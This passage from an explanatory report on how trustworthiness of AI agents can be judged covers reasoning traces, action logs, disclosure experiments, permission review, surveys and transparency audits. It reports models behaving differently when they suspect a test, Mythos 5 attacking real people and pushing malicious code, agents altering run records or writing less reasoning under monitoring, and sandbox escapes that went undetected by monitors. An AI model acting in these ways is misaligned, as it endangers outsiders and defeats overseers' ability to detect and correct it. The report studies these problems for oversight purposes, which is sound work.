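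Anthropic has checked its models' internal states, as well as their text, for suspicion that they are being tested. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, reports that in 43% of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2 and 32% for Opus 5, readings of the model's internal state linked awareness of a test to a specific choice. cheema objects that Anthropic barely estimates how far this awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, Anthropic reported that an earlier model, Mythos Preview, had privately considered that it might be in a test in about 29% of transcripts. These percentages come from different tests and measure different things, so they do not form a trend with the 96%.

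Newer Claude models behaved better than Mythos 5 in tests, but AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether the cause was better training or the models' awareness of being tested, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). Both explanations predict good test results, so the results alone cannot show which is correct.

During an AISI test in July 2026, Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security Incident*, recreated the situation in simulation. The model often reasoned that its targets were simulated, but its justifications were invalid. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. The researchers recommend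 that testers treat such behaviour as important evidence even if the model's reasoning describes the situation as a simulation.

### Are imperfect traces worth reading?

The best-known case for reading traces is *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), by Korbak, Balesni and colleagues from several AI companies and research institutes. They argue that a model has to use its written reasoning as working memory on hard enough tasks, so some of the reasoning behind a complicated plan must appear in the text. Models also tend to write down their intentions even when they do not need to. Korbak and colleagues accept that monitoring traces will miss some bad behaviour, and warn that changes in training could make traces less informative.

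Experiments at METR support the first part of the argument. *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (Von Arx, Deng and colleagues, 2025) repeated the hint tests with clues too complicated for the models to exploit without working them out. The models nearly always mentioned these clues. Chen and colleagues' low scores may therefore apply mainly to influences that need no thought. A trace would be more likely to reveal a plan to hide an overpayment across several bookings than a slight preference for the first fare on the page.

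Traces have also been useful in practice. 凤凰网 reports that when OpenAI's agents tried to alter their run records, their reasoning remained transparent. AISI considers monitoring useful, particularly when misbehaviour is hard to hide or requires long reasoning.

On the other hand, a reassuring trace could make people less careful. *Innocent-looking AI reasoning can make bad behavior harder to catch* (Brodsky, 2026) reports research suggesting that monitoring can fail when the reasoning is the main clue that something has gone wrong. Qwen's rationalisations and Mythos 5's invalid justifications could mislead a reader. Anthropic found internal signs that Mythos 5 recognised some of its reckless actions as transgressive while it took them, but a reader could not rely on the trace to show this. OpenAI found that its agents wrote much less reasoning when told that a monitor was watching.

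Both sides can be right because a trace that mentions a hidden influence is stronger evidence than one that doesn't. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a sponsored listing determined the agent's choice of flight. If the trace mentions this influence, the traveller has strong evidence of it. If models mention such influences 25% of the time, as Claude 3.7 Sonnet did with hints, a trace that doesn't mention it lowers the probability only from 20% to about 16%. With a mention rate of 90%, the probability would fall to about 2%.

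The argument from working memory also covers fewer tasks as models improve. It still applies to reasoning that a model cannot do without writing it down, but GPT-6 Astra raised that limit from problems that take a student about six minutes to problems that take about 40. Most decisions in booking a trip are now easier than that, so clean traces from a ticket agent deserve little weight.

### What a log or a result can settle

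The traveller's agent might make any of these claims:

| Claim | How to check it | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| "I booked the 6 a.m. flight" | Look up the booking with the airline | Very little |
| "I compared every Friday fare" | See which fares the log shows the agent opening | Whether they affected its choice |
| "This was the cheapest fare" | Repeat the search immediately | Whether prices have changed since |
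| "I fixed the fault and the tests passed" | Read the full test output and confirm which version it covers | Conditions the tests left out |
| "I chose this flight for its price" | Run the task again with different prices | The reason on the first occasion |

The last check uses the same logic as the hint tests. If the agent keeps choosing the same airline after its fares rise above its competitors' fares, price was probably not the reason. The start-up, unlike the traveller, can run this experiment hundreds of times on a copy of the site.

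Even a complete action log can fail to expose what an agent did, because someone has to recognise what the entries add up to. AISI asked models to try to break out of a simulated sandbox, a restricted computing environment, while a monitor watched their actions but not their reasoning. In the least protected sandbox, 45% of the attempts that Mythos 5.2 carried out succeeded without triggering an alert, compared with under 15% for earlier models, 凤凰网 reports. The 45% excludes the 64% of runs in which the model refused, so undetected escapes made up about 16% of all runs. AISI tested a version of the model with its safeguards switched off.

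Checking a summary is easier than detecting an escape, because the checker knows from the summary what to look for in the log. Yang and colleagues built a tool that uses GPT-6 Astra to split a report into separate claims and compare each with the log. It found 87% of the claims that human reviewers had marked as false or unsupported, and 91% of its alarms were correct. When they simply asked the same model to find unfaithful claims, it found 60%, and 79% of its alarms were correct. The tool also flagged some claims that the reviewers had accepted, including one it flagged because nobody had confirmed the existence of a file that a successful installation would normally create.

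## How people respond to disclosure, explanations and errors

A notice can tell a traveller that she is talking to an AI, and a log can expose a false report, but neither helps her unless she acts differently as a result. Researchers have used experiments, surveys and records of agent use to study how people respond. Some of the experiments measured only trust or sales. Fewer studies have measured whether a notice or an explanation helps people catch more errors, which a traveller needs to know before she pays for a ticket.

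### A sales call from a bot

*Machines versus Humans* (Luo, Tong and colleagues, 2019), a well-known field experiment on AI disclosure that predates today's language models, analysed sales calls to more than 6,200 customers. Each customer was randomly assigned to a human worker or a chatbot that kept to a tight structure. Chatbots that did not disclose that they were bots sold as much as proficient workers and four times as much as inexperienced ones. Telling customers before the conversation that they were dealing with a chatbot cut purchases by more than 79.7%.

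Customers considered the disclosed bot less knowledgeable and less empathetic. Luo and colleagues attribute this to a bias against machines, since the bots sold well when customers did not know they were dealing with a bot. That explanation is fair as far as selling goes, but the bots may not have advised customers well. Purchase figures cannot show whether the offer was good for the customers who declined it.

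The drop in sales was smaller when the bot disclosed late in the call and when the customer had used AI before. Late disclosure probably protects sales because the customer hears the pitch first. In the European Union, Article 50 of the AI Act now rules out late disclosure by requiring the notice no later than the first interaction. The smaller drop among experienced customers suggests that disclosure would reduce sales less today, because far more people have used AI than in 2019. If the loss is still large, an airline that discloses voluntarily will lose business to competitors that don't, so even an honest airline has reason to want a rule that applies to every airline.

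### Fewer acceptances can be an improvement

Suppose a ticket agent makes 100 recommendations, of which 80 are right. Its operator then adds a notice that the adviser is an AI and can make mistakes, and customers become more careful:

| | Right, accepted | Right, rejected | Wrong, accepted | Wrong, rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the notice | 76 | 4 | 14 | 6 |
| After the notice | 64 | 16 | 4 | 16 |

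Acceptance falls from 90 to 68, which looks bad to the operator, but the effect on customers depends on how much they lose from each kind of mistake. If a customer loses W by accepting a wrong recommendation and R by rejecting a right one, customers' total loss is 14W + 4R before the notice and 4W + 16R after it. The notice prevents 10W of loss and adds 12R, so customers gain if W is more than 1.2 times R.

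For a non-refundable ticket, accepting a wrong choice might cost 300 euros, and rejecting a good one might cost 20 euros in extra searching. The total loss then falls from 4,280 euros to 1,520. For seat selection, a bad seat costs perhaps 10 euros and searching again still costs 20, so the total loss rises from 220 euros to 360.

The notice helps in this example mainly because customers' acceptance of wrong recommendations fell more than their acceptance of right ones. Had they accepted a quarter fewer of each, the notice would have helped only if W were more than about 5.4 times R.

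Counting correct decisions would miss all this, and a questionnaire about trust would reveal even less. Customers made 82 correct decisions before the notice (76 acceptances and 6 rejections) and 80 after it, a slight decline even for the non-refundable tickets.

### Playing a game with a bot

Disclosure can also leave people worse off. Ishowo-Oloko, Bonnefon and colleagues (2019), in *Behavioural evidence for a transparency–efficiency tradeoff in human–machine cooperation*, had people play a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which both players do well if they cooperate but each can gain in any one round by betraying the other. Each participant played against a person or a bot, and was told either the truth or a lie about which it was. This separated the effect of the label from the effect of how the partner played.

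Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues found that bots were better than humans at getting people to cooperate, but telling people that their partner was a bot cancelled this advantage. Participants did not get over their bias against bots as they experienced the bot's cooperative play. According to the magazine article *People Don't Learn to Trust Bots*, the bot played 50 rounds against at least 150 people in each version of the experiment. In a further test, telling players that people do better if they treat the bot as a human made no difference.

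Disclosure could disadvantage a traveller in the same way if her agent phoned a small hotel, said it was an AI and got a less helpful answer than she would have got herself. It is unclear how often this would happen, because a clerk taking one call is in a different position from someone playing 50 rounds for points, and the clerk's employer wants the booking.

### Admitting that AI helped

Disclosure can also concern a person's use of AI, as when a human travel consultant tells a client that AI drafted the itinerary. In *The Transparency Dilemma*, Schilke and Reimann (2025) tested how disclosing AI use affects trust in the person who discloses it. Across 13 experiments with more than 5,000 participants, disclosure consistently lowered trust, according to the University of Arizona's *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows*. The tasks ranged from writing messages to analysing data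 and making art, and the people disclosing included supervisors, subordinates and professors.

Disclosure of AI use reduced trust whether it was voluntary or compulsory. The drop was smaller among people who liked technology and thought AI was accurate. Schilke and Reimann argue that trust fell because people see work done with AI as less legitimate. UVA Darden's *AI disclosure dilemma* describes experiments on AI-written news in which disclosure also reduced trust.

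Trust fell further when a third party exposed the use of AI than when the person using it disclosed it. Suppose disclosure lowers a client's trust in a consultant by 10 points and exposure lowers it by 20. If the consultant cares only about the client's trust, she will stay silent unless she thinks the chance of exposure is above 50%. Operators of software agents may face a similar choice, and they would have more reason to be honest if outsiders could easily find out what they had not disclosed.

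These results are about trust in people, so they may not carry over to agents. They also don't show whether the lower trust was justified, since an itinerary drafted with AI may be better or worse than one drafted without it. The University of Arizona's *Being honest about using AI at work makes people trust you less* says it is unclear whether the penalty will fade as AI becomes more common and more reliable.

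### Does seeing the workings help?

An explanation should help more than a notice, because it could let a traveller tell good recommendations from bad ones. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues tested this idea in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), a series of experiments with 3,800 participants. People estimated the prices of New York apartments with advice from a simple statistical model. Some could see how the model weighted each feature, while others saw only its predictions.

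Participants who saw the workings of a model with few features were better at guessing what it would predict, but they did not follow its advice more closely. Seeing the workings also made people worse at noticing the model's large mistakes, apparently because the extra information overloaded them.

A modern agent can instead show its user a plan before it acts. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) studied 248 people who supervised an agent running on GPT-3.5 Turbo, an early OpenAI model. The six simulated tasks included currency exchange, setting an alarm, planning a trip to Japan and booking flights between London and Amsterdam. For each task, the agent wrote a step-by-step plan, then carried it out. Some participants could edit the plan, some could approve or correct each action, some could do both, and the rest could only watch.

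Three of the initial plans were sound and three had flaws. Among participants who could not edit the plans, an average of 87% trusted the sound ones, and the same share trusted the flawed ones. Participants who could edit the plans were no better at judging which to trust.

He and colleagues asked participants whether a plan could produce a correct outcome, but scored their answers against experts' ratings of the plan itself. This made some of the participants' trust look more misplaced than it was. The experts rated the plan for a credit card payment poorly, yet the agent working alone made that payment correctly 78% of the time, so participants who trusted the plan were usually right about the outcome. The plan for the Japan trip was sound, but the agent working alone picked a suitable itinerary only 6% of the time. The published scores imply that participants in the group where the agent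 worked alone trusted at least 60% of the wrong results, which is harder to excuse.

The share of tasks completed correctly is a better guide to whether supervision helped:

| Task | Agent alone | People approve actions | People edit the plan | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Currency exchange | 0% | 0% | 10% | 13% |
| Japan trip | 6% | 23% | 3% | 22% |
| Weekday alarm | 95% | 89% | 75% | 82% |
| London–Amsterdam flights | 98% | 91% | 92% | 90% |
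| Average of all six tasks | 54% | 53% | 47% | 56% |

People caught some errors when the agent was usually wrong. The agent could perform only one action per step, but the currency plan put two transactions in one step, and a few people who could edit the plan split that step. On the alarm task, where the plan was already correct, editing did significant harm. The differences in the overall averages were not statistically significant, and supervision took more mental effort.

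The flight task shows a difficulty that will grow as agents improve, although the differences in its results were small enough to be due to chance. When an agent gets 98 of 100 bookings right, a supervisor can fix at most two errors but could spoil any of the other 98 bookings. If she wrongly changes 3% of the good ones, she spoils about three bookings, which is more than she could fix by catching both errors.

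GPT-3.5 Turbo made many mistakes that current models would not. The participants were also crowd workers with little at stake, since they earned a bonus of only five pence for each good plan or correct result. People spending their own money might check more carefully.

### Approving actions one at a time

Many coding agents ask for permission before they run a command, so programmers who use them review requests all day. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a test of how well people review these requests. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, the text of one permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command. Approving it caused no harm.

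The testers caught the command 13.6% of the time. They blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Fisher and Galluzzo of NIST warned about this habit of clicking "allow" without reading.

Anthropic's automated check, called auto mode, blocked 937 of the same commands (89%), including 800 that the testers had approved. The testers blocked only 6 that auto mode had allowed, so their review would have added almost nothing to it.

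Anthropic published these figures to justify making auto mode the default, but they do not include how many safe commands the check would have blocked in the same sessions. That number matters because a check that blocked every command would catch 100% of the dangerous ones. The testers also worked in a test environment, where a bad command could not destroy code they cared about. But they caught only 13.6% of dangerous commands, so programmers could be several times more careful with their own work and still miss most of them.

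Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI tools, accepts that auto mode is better than constant requests for approval, but he points out that it still let through 11% of the dangerous commands. He worries more about prompt injection, where hostile text misdirects the agent.

In ordinary use, Claude Code's users approve 97% of permission requests but reject 39% of the plans it presents. Anthropic infers that people examine plans more closely. They may well, since one plan is easier to consider than dozens of commands. But rejecting a plan is also a normal way to ask for something different, and most commands are harmless, so even a perfect reviewer would approve 97% of them if 3% were bad.

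### What people say about trust

Surveys reach far more people than experiments do, but they depend heavily on the wording of the question. Stack Overflow's *Developer Survey 2026* (2026), from a question-and-answer site for programmers, asked how far respondents trusted the output of AI tools and agents at work. The 14,304 answers were:

| Answer | Share |
|---|---|
| Trust it when they can easily verify it | 48.0% |
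| Trust it for many tasks, but not important decisions | 16.3% |
| Trust it for low-risk tasks only | 16.3% |
| Do not trust it for most tasks | 12.3% |
| Trust it for many tasks, including important decisions | 6.6% |
| Not sure, or do not use AI | 0.5% |

Stack Overflow adds up the four answers that express some trust and reports that more than 87% of respondents trust AI's output to some degree, "a huge increase from 31% last year". The comparison is misleading because the question changed. Stack Overflow's *Developer Survey 2025* (2025) asked how much respondents trusted the accuracy of AI output, and found that 33% trusted and 46% distrusted it. A programmer who accepts only code that she has tested could have answered "somewhat distrust" in 2025 and counted towards the 87% in 2026 without changing her mind.

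The 2026 answers are more useful when read separately. Nearly half of the respondents say their trust depends on being able to check AI's output, which is close to calibrated trust. Very few would rely on AI for important decisions, and their reported use is consistent with that. Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026) reports that 73% of those who use coding assistants or agents do so daily, but that only 20% use AI to deploy, operate or troubleshoot production systems, the live software that customers depend on.

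Frequent users also trust AI more. Stack Overflow's *Domain expertise still wanted* (2026) reports that 49% of daily users trusted it in the 2025 survey, compared with 30% of weekly users. Using AI may have built their trust, but people who already trusted it may also have used it more, while those it disappointed cut back. A survey taken at one time cannot distinguish these explanations. The respondents are also not a random sample. They volunteer, mostly after seeing the survey promoted on Stack Overflow's website, blog or email list, according to Our World in Data's *Share of professional software developers using AI tools* (2026).

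Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI* reports on interviews that an AI interviewer held with 80,508 Claude users in 159 countries in December 2025. When asked how AI could develop in ways they would not want, 26.7% raised unreliability, the most common concern. Across the whole interview, 37% described unreliability as an obstacle to good decisions, while 22% mentioned better decisions as a benefit. Of those who described unreliability this way, 79% had seen the problem themselves.

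Nearly half of the lawyers interviewed had encountered unreliability first-hand, yet lawyers also reported the highest rate of actual benefits to their decisions. Everyone interviewed was still using Claude, so the study probably understates how often unreliability makes people stop using AI. The AI interviewer also asked about hopes before concerns, and another AI model classified the answers.

### What people let agents do

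Usage records show what people did, so they avoid the problem of wording. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) draws on millions of interactions from late 2025 and early 2026. People who had used Claude Code for fewer than 50 sessions let it act without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while those with 750 sessions did so in more than 40%.

Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, from approving each step to watching the work and intervening when something goes wrong. This is plausible, but part of the increase may occur because users who have turned approvals off can no longer stop a bad command by refusing it and have to interrupt instead.

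Users sometimes interrupt an agent without having found an error. In 32% of cases the user was supplying missing context or a correction. In 17% the agent was slow, had hung or was doing too much, and in 7% the user already had enough help to carry on alone. The records also compare different people, because users who reach 750 sessions have kept finding the agent worth using, while many who found it unreliable will have stopped long before.

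By the summer, many users had stopped reviewing most commands. The August article on auto mode reports that 62% of users had at some point turned off permission checks or told Claude Code to stop asking about shell commands, which can change or delete files. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks off.

On Anthropic's public API, which other companies use to build agents, people were involved in some way in 87% of the actions on the simplest tasks and 67% of those on the most complex. Approving every step is less practical when a task has hundreds of them. Only 0.8% of the actions appeared irreversible, though a model made these classifications without access to everything that a customer's own software did afterwards.

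### Why trust and reliance come apart

In the 2025 Stack Overflow survey, about 79% of respondents used AI tools, but only 33% trusted their accuracy. At least 45% therefore used tools whose accuracy they did not say they trusted. This can be sensible when checking is quick. Suppose a programming task takes an hour by hand, an agent gets it right 70% of the time, and testing its work takes five minutes. Trying the agent first takes an average of 5 + 0.3 × 60, or 23 minutes, even if the programmer throws away every failed attempt. She saves 37 minutes on average, although the agent is too unreliable to use without checking.

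A traveller might say that she trusts the agent as much as the programmer does but still refuse to let it buy tickets, because she would discover its mistakes only at the airport.

Inattention also leads people to act against their stated views. A user can believe that agents need supervision and still approve the fifty-first request without reading it. A survey would record her belief, while the agent's log would record her approval in the same way as one she had thought about.

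A change in default settings can make people rely on an agent more without making them trust it more. Until August 2026, Claude Code asked for approval unless the user chose otherwise. From 14 August, new sessions on several plans started in auto mode unless the user had already set a different default. Any rise after that date in actions taken without the user's approval would be partly due to Anthropic changing the default. The earlier rise among experienced users is better evidence of growing trust because they had to change a setting themselves, although some may have done so only because the approval requests annoyed them.

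The travel start-up could learn more by combining the methods. It could show a random half of its customers the fares its agent had compared, then occasionally plant a wrong recommendation in both groups and correct it before anyone paid. Counting how many right and wrong recommendations each group accepted would give it the four numbers from the earlier example. It would need about 610 planted errors in each group to distinguish a catch rate of 14% from one of 20% with reasonable confidence. It would also have to tell customers in general terms that it runs such tests, which might make them more careful.

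## Audits of what agent developers publish

A traveller choosing between two software agents that book tickets cannot run experiments on them first, but she can read the manuals, safety policies and system cards that their makers publish. One research group has audited these documents for agent products, and another has audited those from the companies that build the underlying models. Both groups found much more published information about what the products can do than about their risks.

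### Thirty agents, 45 questions each

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) covers 30 widely used agents, with 45 pieces of information on each. Twelve were chat assistants with tools, five were browser agents, and 13 were platforms that businesses use to build agents for their own work. The researchers used only public information available by 31 December 2025 and did not test the agents. A second researcher reviewed every entry. Developers had four weeks to correct the entries, but only four of the 30 sent substantive comments.

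The researchers found no information for 227 of the 1,350 entries. Most of these gaps were in safety, evaluation and social impact, where 135 of the 240 entries (56%) were blank, compared with about 8% of the other entries.

| Condition | What the documents showed | Agents, out of 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | No documented practice of disclosing by default that the agent is an AI | 21 |
| | Stable User-Agent strings and IP address ranges | 7 |
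| | Traffic that looks like an ordinary Chrome browser | 6 |
| | Signed web requests | 1 |
| Reliability and safety | Scores on capability benchmarks | 9 |
| | No internal safety results | 25 |
| | No information on outside testing | 23 |
| Transparency | Detailed records of actions, with visible reasoning | 10 |
| | Summarised reasoning without detailed records | 6 |

Seven developers publish details that an airline could compare with incoming traffic, although User-Agent strings are easy to copy. Only ChatGPT Agent signs its requests. The six agents that resemble Chrome also use home or local IP addresses, so the airline would struggle to distinguish them from customers. This isn't necessarily deliberate, since an agent running in a traveller's own browser uses the traveller's IP address. But the company Browser Use advertises that its agent gets past systems designed to block bots and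 browses "like a human".

The platforms for businesses generally leave AI disclosure to their customers, so an airline that built a booking agent on one of them would have to tell passengers itself that the agent is an AI. The count of 21 predates the European Union's disclosure duty, which took effect in August 2026, so more agents may disclose now.

The Index is less useful on reliability, because none of its main findings concerns repeated runs. A traveller could not learn from it whether an agent that booked one trip correctly would do so five times in a row.

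Ten agents had detailed records that would let a user see, for example, which fares the agent had opened, though the visible reasoning might omit what actually decided the agent's choice. Twelve agents offered no monitoring of their use, or only a notice when users reached a limit. Four agents that can act autonomously, including IBM watsonx, had no documented way to stop them.

### System cards for agents

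A system card for a model is a poor substitute for one that covers the agent. An agent can cause harm directly, while a chatbot usually causes harm only when a person acts on its answer. An agent's behaviour also depends on its tools, memory and permissions, which tests of the model alone may leave out.

Staufer and colleagues found agent-specific system cards for ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. Elsewhere, they count only ChatGPT Agent and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use as having dedicated cards, so the total depends on how strictly one defines such a card. Of the 13 most autonomous agents, the same four were also the only ones whose developers disclosed any safety evaluations of the agent itself, according to the AI Agent Index's *Further Details*.

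OpenAI's system card for ChatGPT Agent covers subjects including jailbreaks (attempts to talk a model out of its rules), false statements, fairness, hacking ability and help with weapons of mass destruction. These results matter to a regulator, but someone using the agent to book travel also needs to know how often it buys the wrong ticket.

### When several firms build one agent

Suppose a software agent books a traveller a ticket to the wrong Portland. The model may have confused the two cities, or the agent software may have passed on the city's name without the state. The travel company that configured the agent may also have told it not to ask customers questions. If nobody had tested the three parts together, each firm could truthfully say that its own part had passed its tests.

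Many agents in the Index are built on another company's model. Only Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Chinese developers run their own models, and most other agents depend on GPT, Claude or Gemini. A model's developer cannot anticipate every tool a customer will connect, and the customer cannot inspect the model. Staufer and colleagues conclude that no single firm is clearly responsible, and that documents about the model alone may give buyers false assurance.

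They compare three products in detail:

| | ChatGPT Agent | Perplexity Comet | HubSpot Breeze |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the company controls | The model, the agent software and the computer it runs on | The browser in which the agent acts | The platform, while OpenAI supplies the models and customers configure the agents |
| When the agent asks for approval | Before sensitive steps such as checkout | Not after a task has started | By default, but agents that start automatically can run without it |
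| Published evidence of safety | A system card for the agent | Research on preventing prompt injection, but no safety results for Comet | Compliance certificates, and a security test without published results |

Responsibility is clearest for ChatGPT Agent, because OpenAI can test the model, software and computer together. But the agent can answer questions and make purchases in the same chat window, so users may not anticipate which requests will have real consequences.

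Perplexity's Comet acts on sites whose owners may have no relationship with the company. Perplexity argues that AI assistants "work just like a human assistant" and so need not obey robots.txt, the file in which site owners list pages that bots should avoid. Amazon has sued Perplexity over Comet.

Responsibility is most divided for Breeze, because HubSpot cannot foresee every use its customers will make of their agents, and the customers cannot inspect OpenAI's models. However, Breeze agents work mainly with a company's own databases and tools, which limits the harm they can do to outsiders. HubSpot's certificates are evidence that it handles data properly, but not that a customer's agent will update the right record.

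### What a blank entry means

Staufer and colleagues wrote "None" only when they had confirmed that something did not exist, and "None found" when they could find no public information about it. Outsiders may therefore have tested some of the 23 agents for which the researchers found no information on outside testing. A supplier might also share its test results privately with large customers.

The opposite error is also possible, because a published claim counts as information even if it is false. If a developer wrote that its agent asks before every payment, the Index would record the claim without anyone making a purchase to test it.

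The audit of model developers gives some idea of how much a document search can miss. Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) scored companies on 100 items for *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* and sent them the initial results. The companies then clarified, corrected or updated an average of 18.9 items, which raised their scores by almost 10 points on average. The team also used an AI search agent for six companies, and it found additional information on about 13 items per company.

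Few agent developers sent corrections, so the Agent Index probably contains similar omissions. Even if the true share of blank safety entries were 10 percentage points lower, it would still be nearly half. The University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds* calls safety disclosure "dangerously lagging". The Index supports the claim that disclosure is lagging, but only tests of the agents could show how dangerous they are.

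The Index is now almost a year old. Its authors still accept corrections, but they do not appear to have published a later edition.

### How open the model developers are

Wan and colleagues scored 13 companies on how many of 100 items they disclosed about their flagship model and its use, with one point per item. The average score was about 41. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each.

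The average had been 58 in 2024, but the two figures are hard to compare. Wan and colleagues replaced or revised all but nine of the items, often making them stricter. The set of companies also changed. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) lists four new entrants, which scored 32, 26, 14 and 14. The other nine companies averaged about 49, so adding the newcomers accounts for roughly half of the fall. Some companies did become less open. In 2024, for example, AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power, energy and carbon emissions involved in training its model, but in 2025 it did not.

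As with agents, companies were more open about capabilities than about risks. Twelve of the 13 published capability tests, but only four evaluated risks before release and published the results at the time. Five named the outside parties they had hired to evaluate risks. All 13 published a change log, but six, including Amazon and Meta, did not explain how they number and retire versions of their models. A travel start-up that rented one of these models might struggle to ensure that its agent was using the version it had tested.

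A company can also earn a point by saying it lacks certain information and naming the party that has it. IBM and Writer, for instance, say they lack data on how the businesses that deploy their models use them. Such a statement is honest, but it doesn't give a buyer the information.

Openness about a model does not guarantee openness about an agent. IBM has the highest score in this index, yet there is no documented way to stop its watsonx agent. Anthropic's score was less than half of IBM's, but Claude Code was the only agent for which Staufer and colleagues found information on all eight safety questions. The two indexes measure different things, and two companies are too few to establish a pattern, but buyers should not treat a company's score as a rating of its agents.

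This index does not appear to have a 2026 edition either. *What Carries Forward?* (2026) applies 24 of the index's indicators to 41 more narrowly defined model entries, and its search for documents ended on 29 August. The paper covers only pretraining, the first main stage of training a model, so it cannot show whether developers have become more open about agents.

### A reliability claim for one configuration

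*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026), a working draft circulated in September, proposes a document that describes an agent as set up by a particular institution. MLCommons, a non-profit that develops AI benchmarks, sponsors the proposal.

A profile claims that an agent works reliably within stated limits. Hsu and colleagues wrote the proposal for banks and say that other industries would need their own definitions. For the ticket agent, a profile might contain the following:

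| Part of the claim | Ticket agent |
|---|---|
| Autonomy | The agent plans the trip, and the traveller approves the purchase |
| Job | Simple return flights on one airline's site |
| Permitted actions | Search fares, hold seats and buy the approved ticket |
| Prohibited actions | Cancel bookings, change account details or pass the task to another agent |
| Controls | A 200-euro limit that the payment system enforces, and a complete action log |
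| Expiry | After one month, or earlier if the model, tools or controls change |

The evidence can be at one of three levels. At Level 1, the institution compiles the profile from its documents and settings without running the agent. At Level 2, it tests the agent in its own environment, and at Level 3, a qualified outsider runs the tests. The overall level is the lowest for any part of the claim, so if outsiders tested the agent's autonomy but nobody tested its spending limit, the overall level is no higher than Level 1. Certain failures also block a Level 2 or Level 3 profile, however good the average results are.

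Hsu and colleagues want more evidence that people review an agent's work than a rule that a person must approve each action. They look for how long reviewers take, how often they edit or reject a proposal, and whether they catch errors that testers have planted. If people approve requests by reflex, the profile must list the agent as more autonomous. An agent whose reviewers did as badly as the testers in Anthropic's experiment on permission requests would probably lose its rating as an agent under human approval.

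With a profile, a buyer could check which combination of model, tools and settings passed the tests, who ran them, and whether anything had changed since. The profile also names an accountable owner, so the buyer would know whom to hold responsible even when several firms supplied the parts. A regulator could use profiles to compare agents at different banks in the same terms. US banking regulators have no shared way to do this, and their April 2026 guidance on model risk excludes agents.

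Cost is one objection to the proposal. Both of its sample profiles expire after a month, and at that rate a bank with 100 agents would need 1,200 renewals a year. Hsu and colleagues would reduce the work by testing an agent-building platform's shared controls once and letting each agent's profile refer to the result. But if those controls failed, every profile that relied on them would become void at the same time. Hsu and colleagues give no cost estimate. They want to measure the effort in trials and would stop if profiles proved too expensive to be worth producing.

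Institutions also have a motive to describe their agents favourably, and they produce the evidence for the first two levels themselves. A bank could define an agent's job so narrowly that the agent was unlikely to fail, although a careful buyer would notice how little the profile covered. The agent may also behave better when it recognises a test. Hsu and colleagues suggest an optional benchmark with hidden, changing scenarios to make it hard to prepare for particular questions. They do not settle how to deal with models that detect they are being tested.

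The evidence behind a profile may include customer data and details of a bank's defences, so an outside assessor could examine it on the bank's premises. The profile would contain a code computed from each confidential file, which would let others check later that nobody had altered the file. They would still have to trust the assessor's judgement of its contents.

Hsu and colleagues have not yet tested the scheme in practice. They also say it is an open question which of a profile's measures best predict real incidents.

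### Reports on models used inside AI companies

Developers use their own models, sometimes before release, to write training code, generate training data and evaluate other models. A fault in one of these internal models could carry over into the model behind a ticket agent, and customers could not trace it.

Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, propose regular reports on these models, including those that are also available to the public. They give priority to four questions:

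- Which worrying behaviours does the developer monitor, and how does it plan to respond to them?
- How do the capabilities of its internal models differ from those of its public ones?
- What safeguards apply to the internal models?
- What share of changes to its training process does a human expert review, and by what methods?

A developer would report after every significant change in how it uses these models, and at least every 90 days. It would publish a summary and give sensitive details only to regulators or trusted evaluators.

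A buyer could use the summaries to compare how carefully developers supervise the models that help build their products, but not to learn whether a particular agent books flights correctly. The summaries would be more useful to regulators, who could, for example, ask for an explanation if the share of training changes that experts review fell from 90% to 40% in one quarter. California's SB 53 already requires large developers to submit quarterly summaries of catastrophic risks from internal use, and New York's RAISE Act has a similar requirement. Charnock and colleagues point out that SB 53 does not specify what developers must disclose about their internal models.

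They expect most of the cost to come at the start, when a developer has to inventory its internal models, but they do not estimate it. They answer most objections about secrecy by separating public from confidential reports. For example, the share of computing power that goes to internal models could reveal a developer's research strategy to competitors, so the public report might give only a rough figure. Details of the monitoring system could help an attacker, or a misaligned model, avoid detection.

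Confidential reports do less to help with embarrassing findings, because a company that expects to have to report its weaknesses may choose not to look for them. A company could also meet a target for human review by having experts approve changes without reading them closely.

Outsiders would find the reports hard to verify. Charnock and colleagues think developers have little incentive to mislead, because regulators could later hold them to what they wrote. But that risk deters a developer only if it expects someone to discover the truth, and discovery is less likely when nobody outside the company can use the model.

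Direct access to a developer's systems lets outsiders check what the developer publishes. Charnock and colleagues describe how David Rein of METR spent three weeks attacking parts of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities. Even an honest report by Anthropic could not have disclosed these, because the company had not yet found them. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI have since given METR access to their most capable internal models for a joint risk assessment.

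## Case reports of agents that broke trust

Incident reports add to audits of what developers disclose about their agents by describing what agents did when something went wrong, often in a situation nobody had thought to test. Five cases from 2025 and 2026 have enough public detail to show how trust broke down and what the companies did about it.

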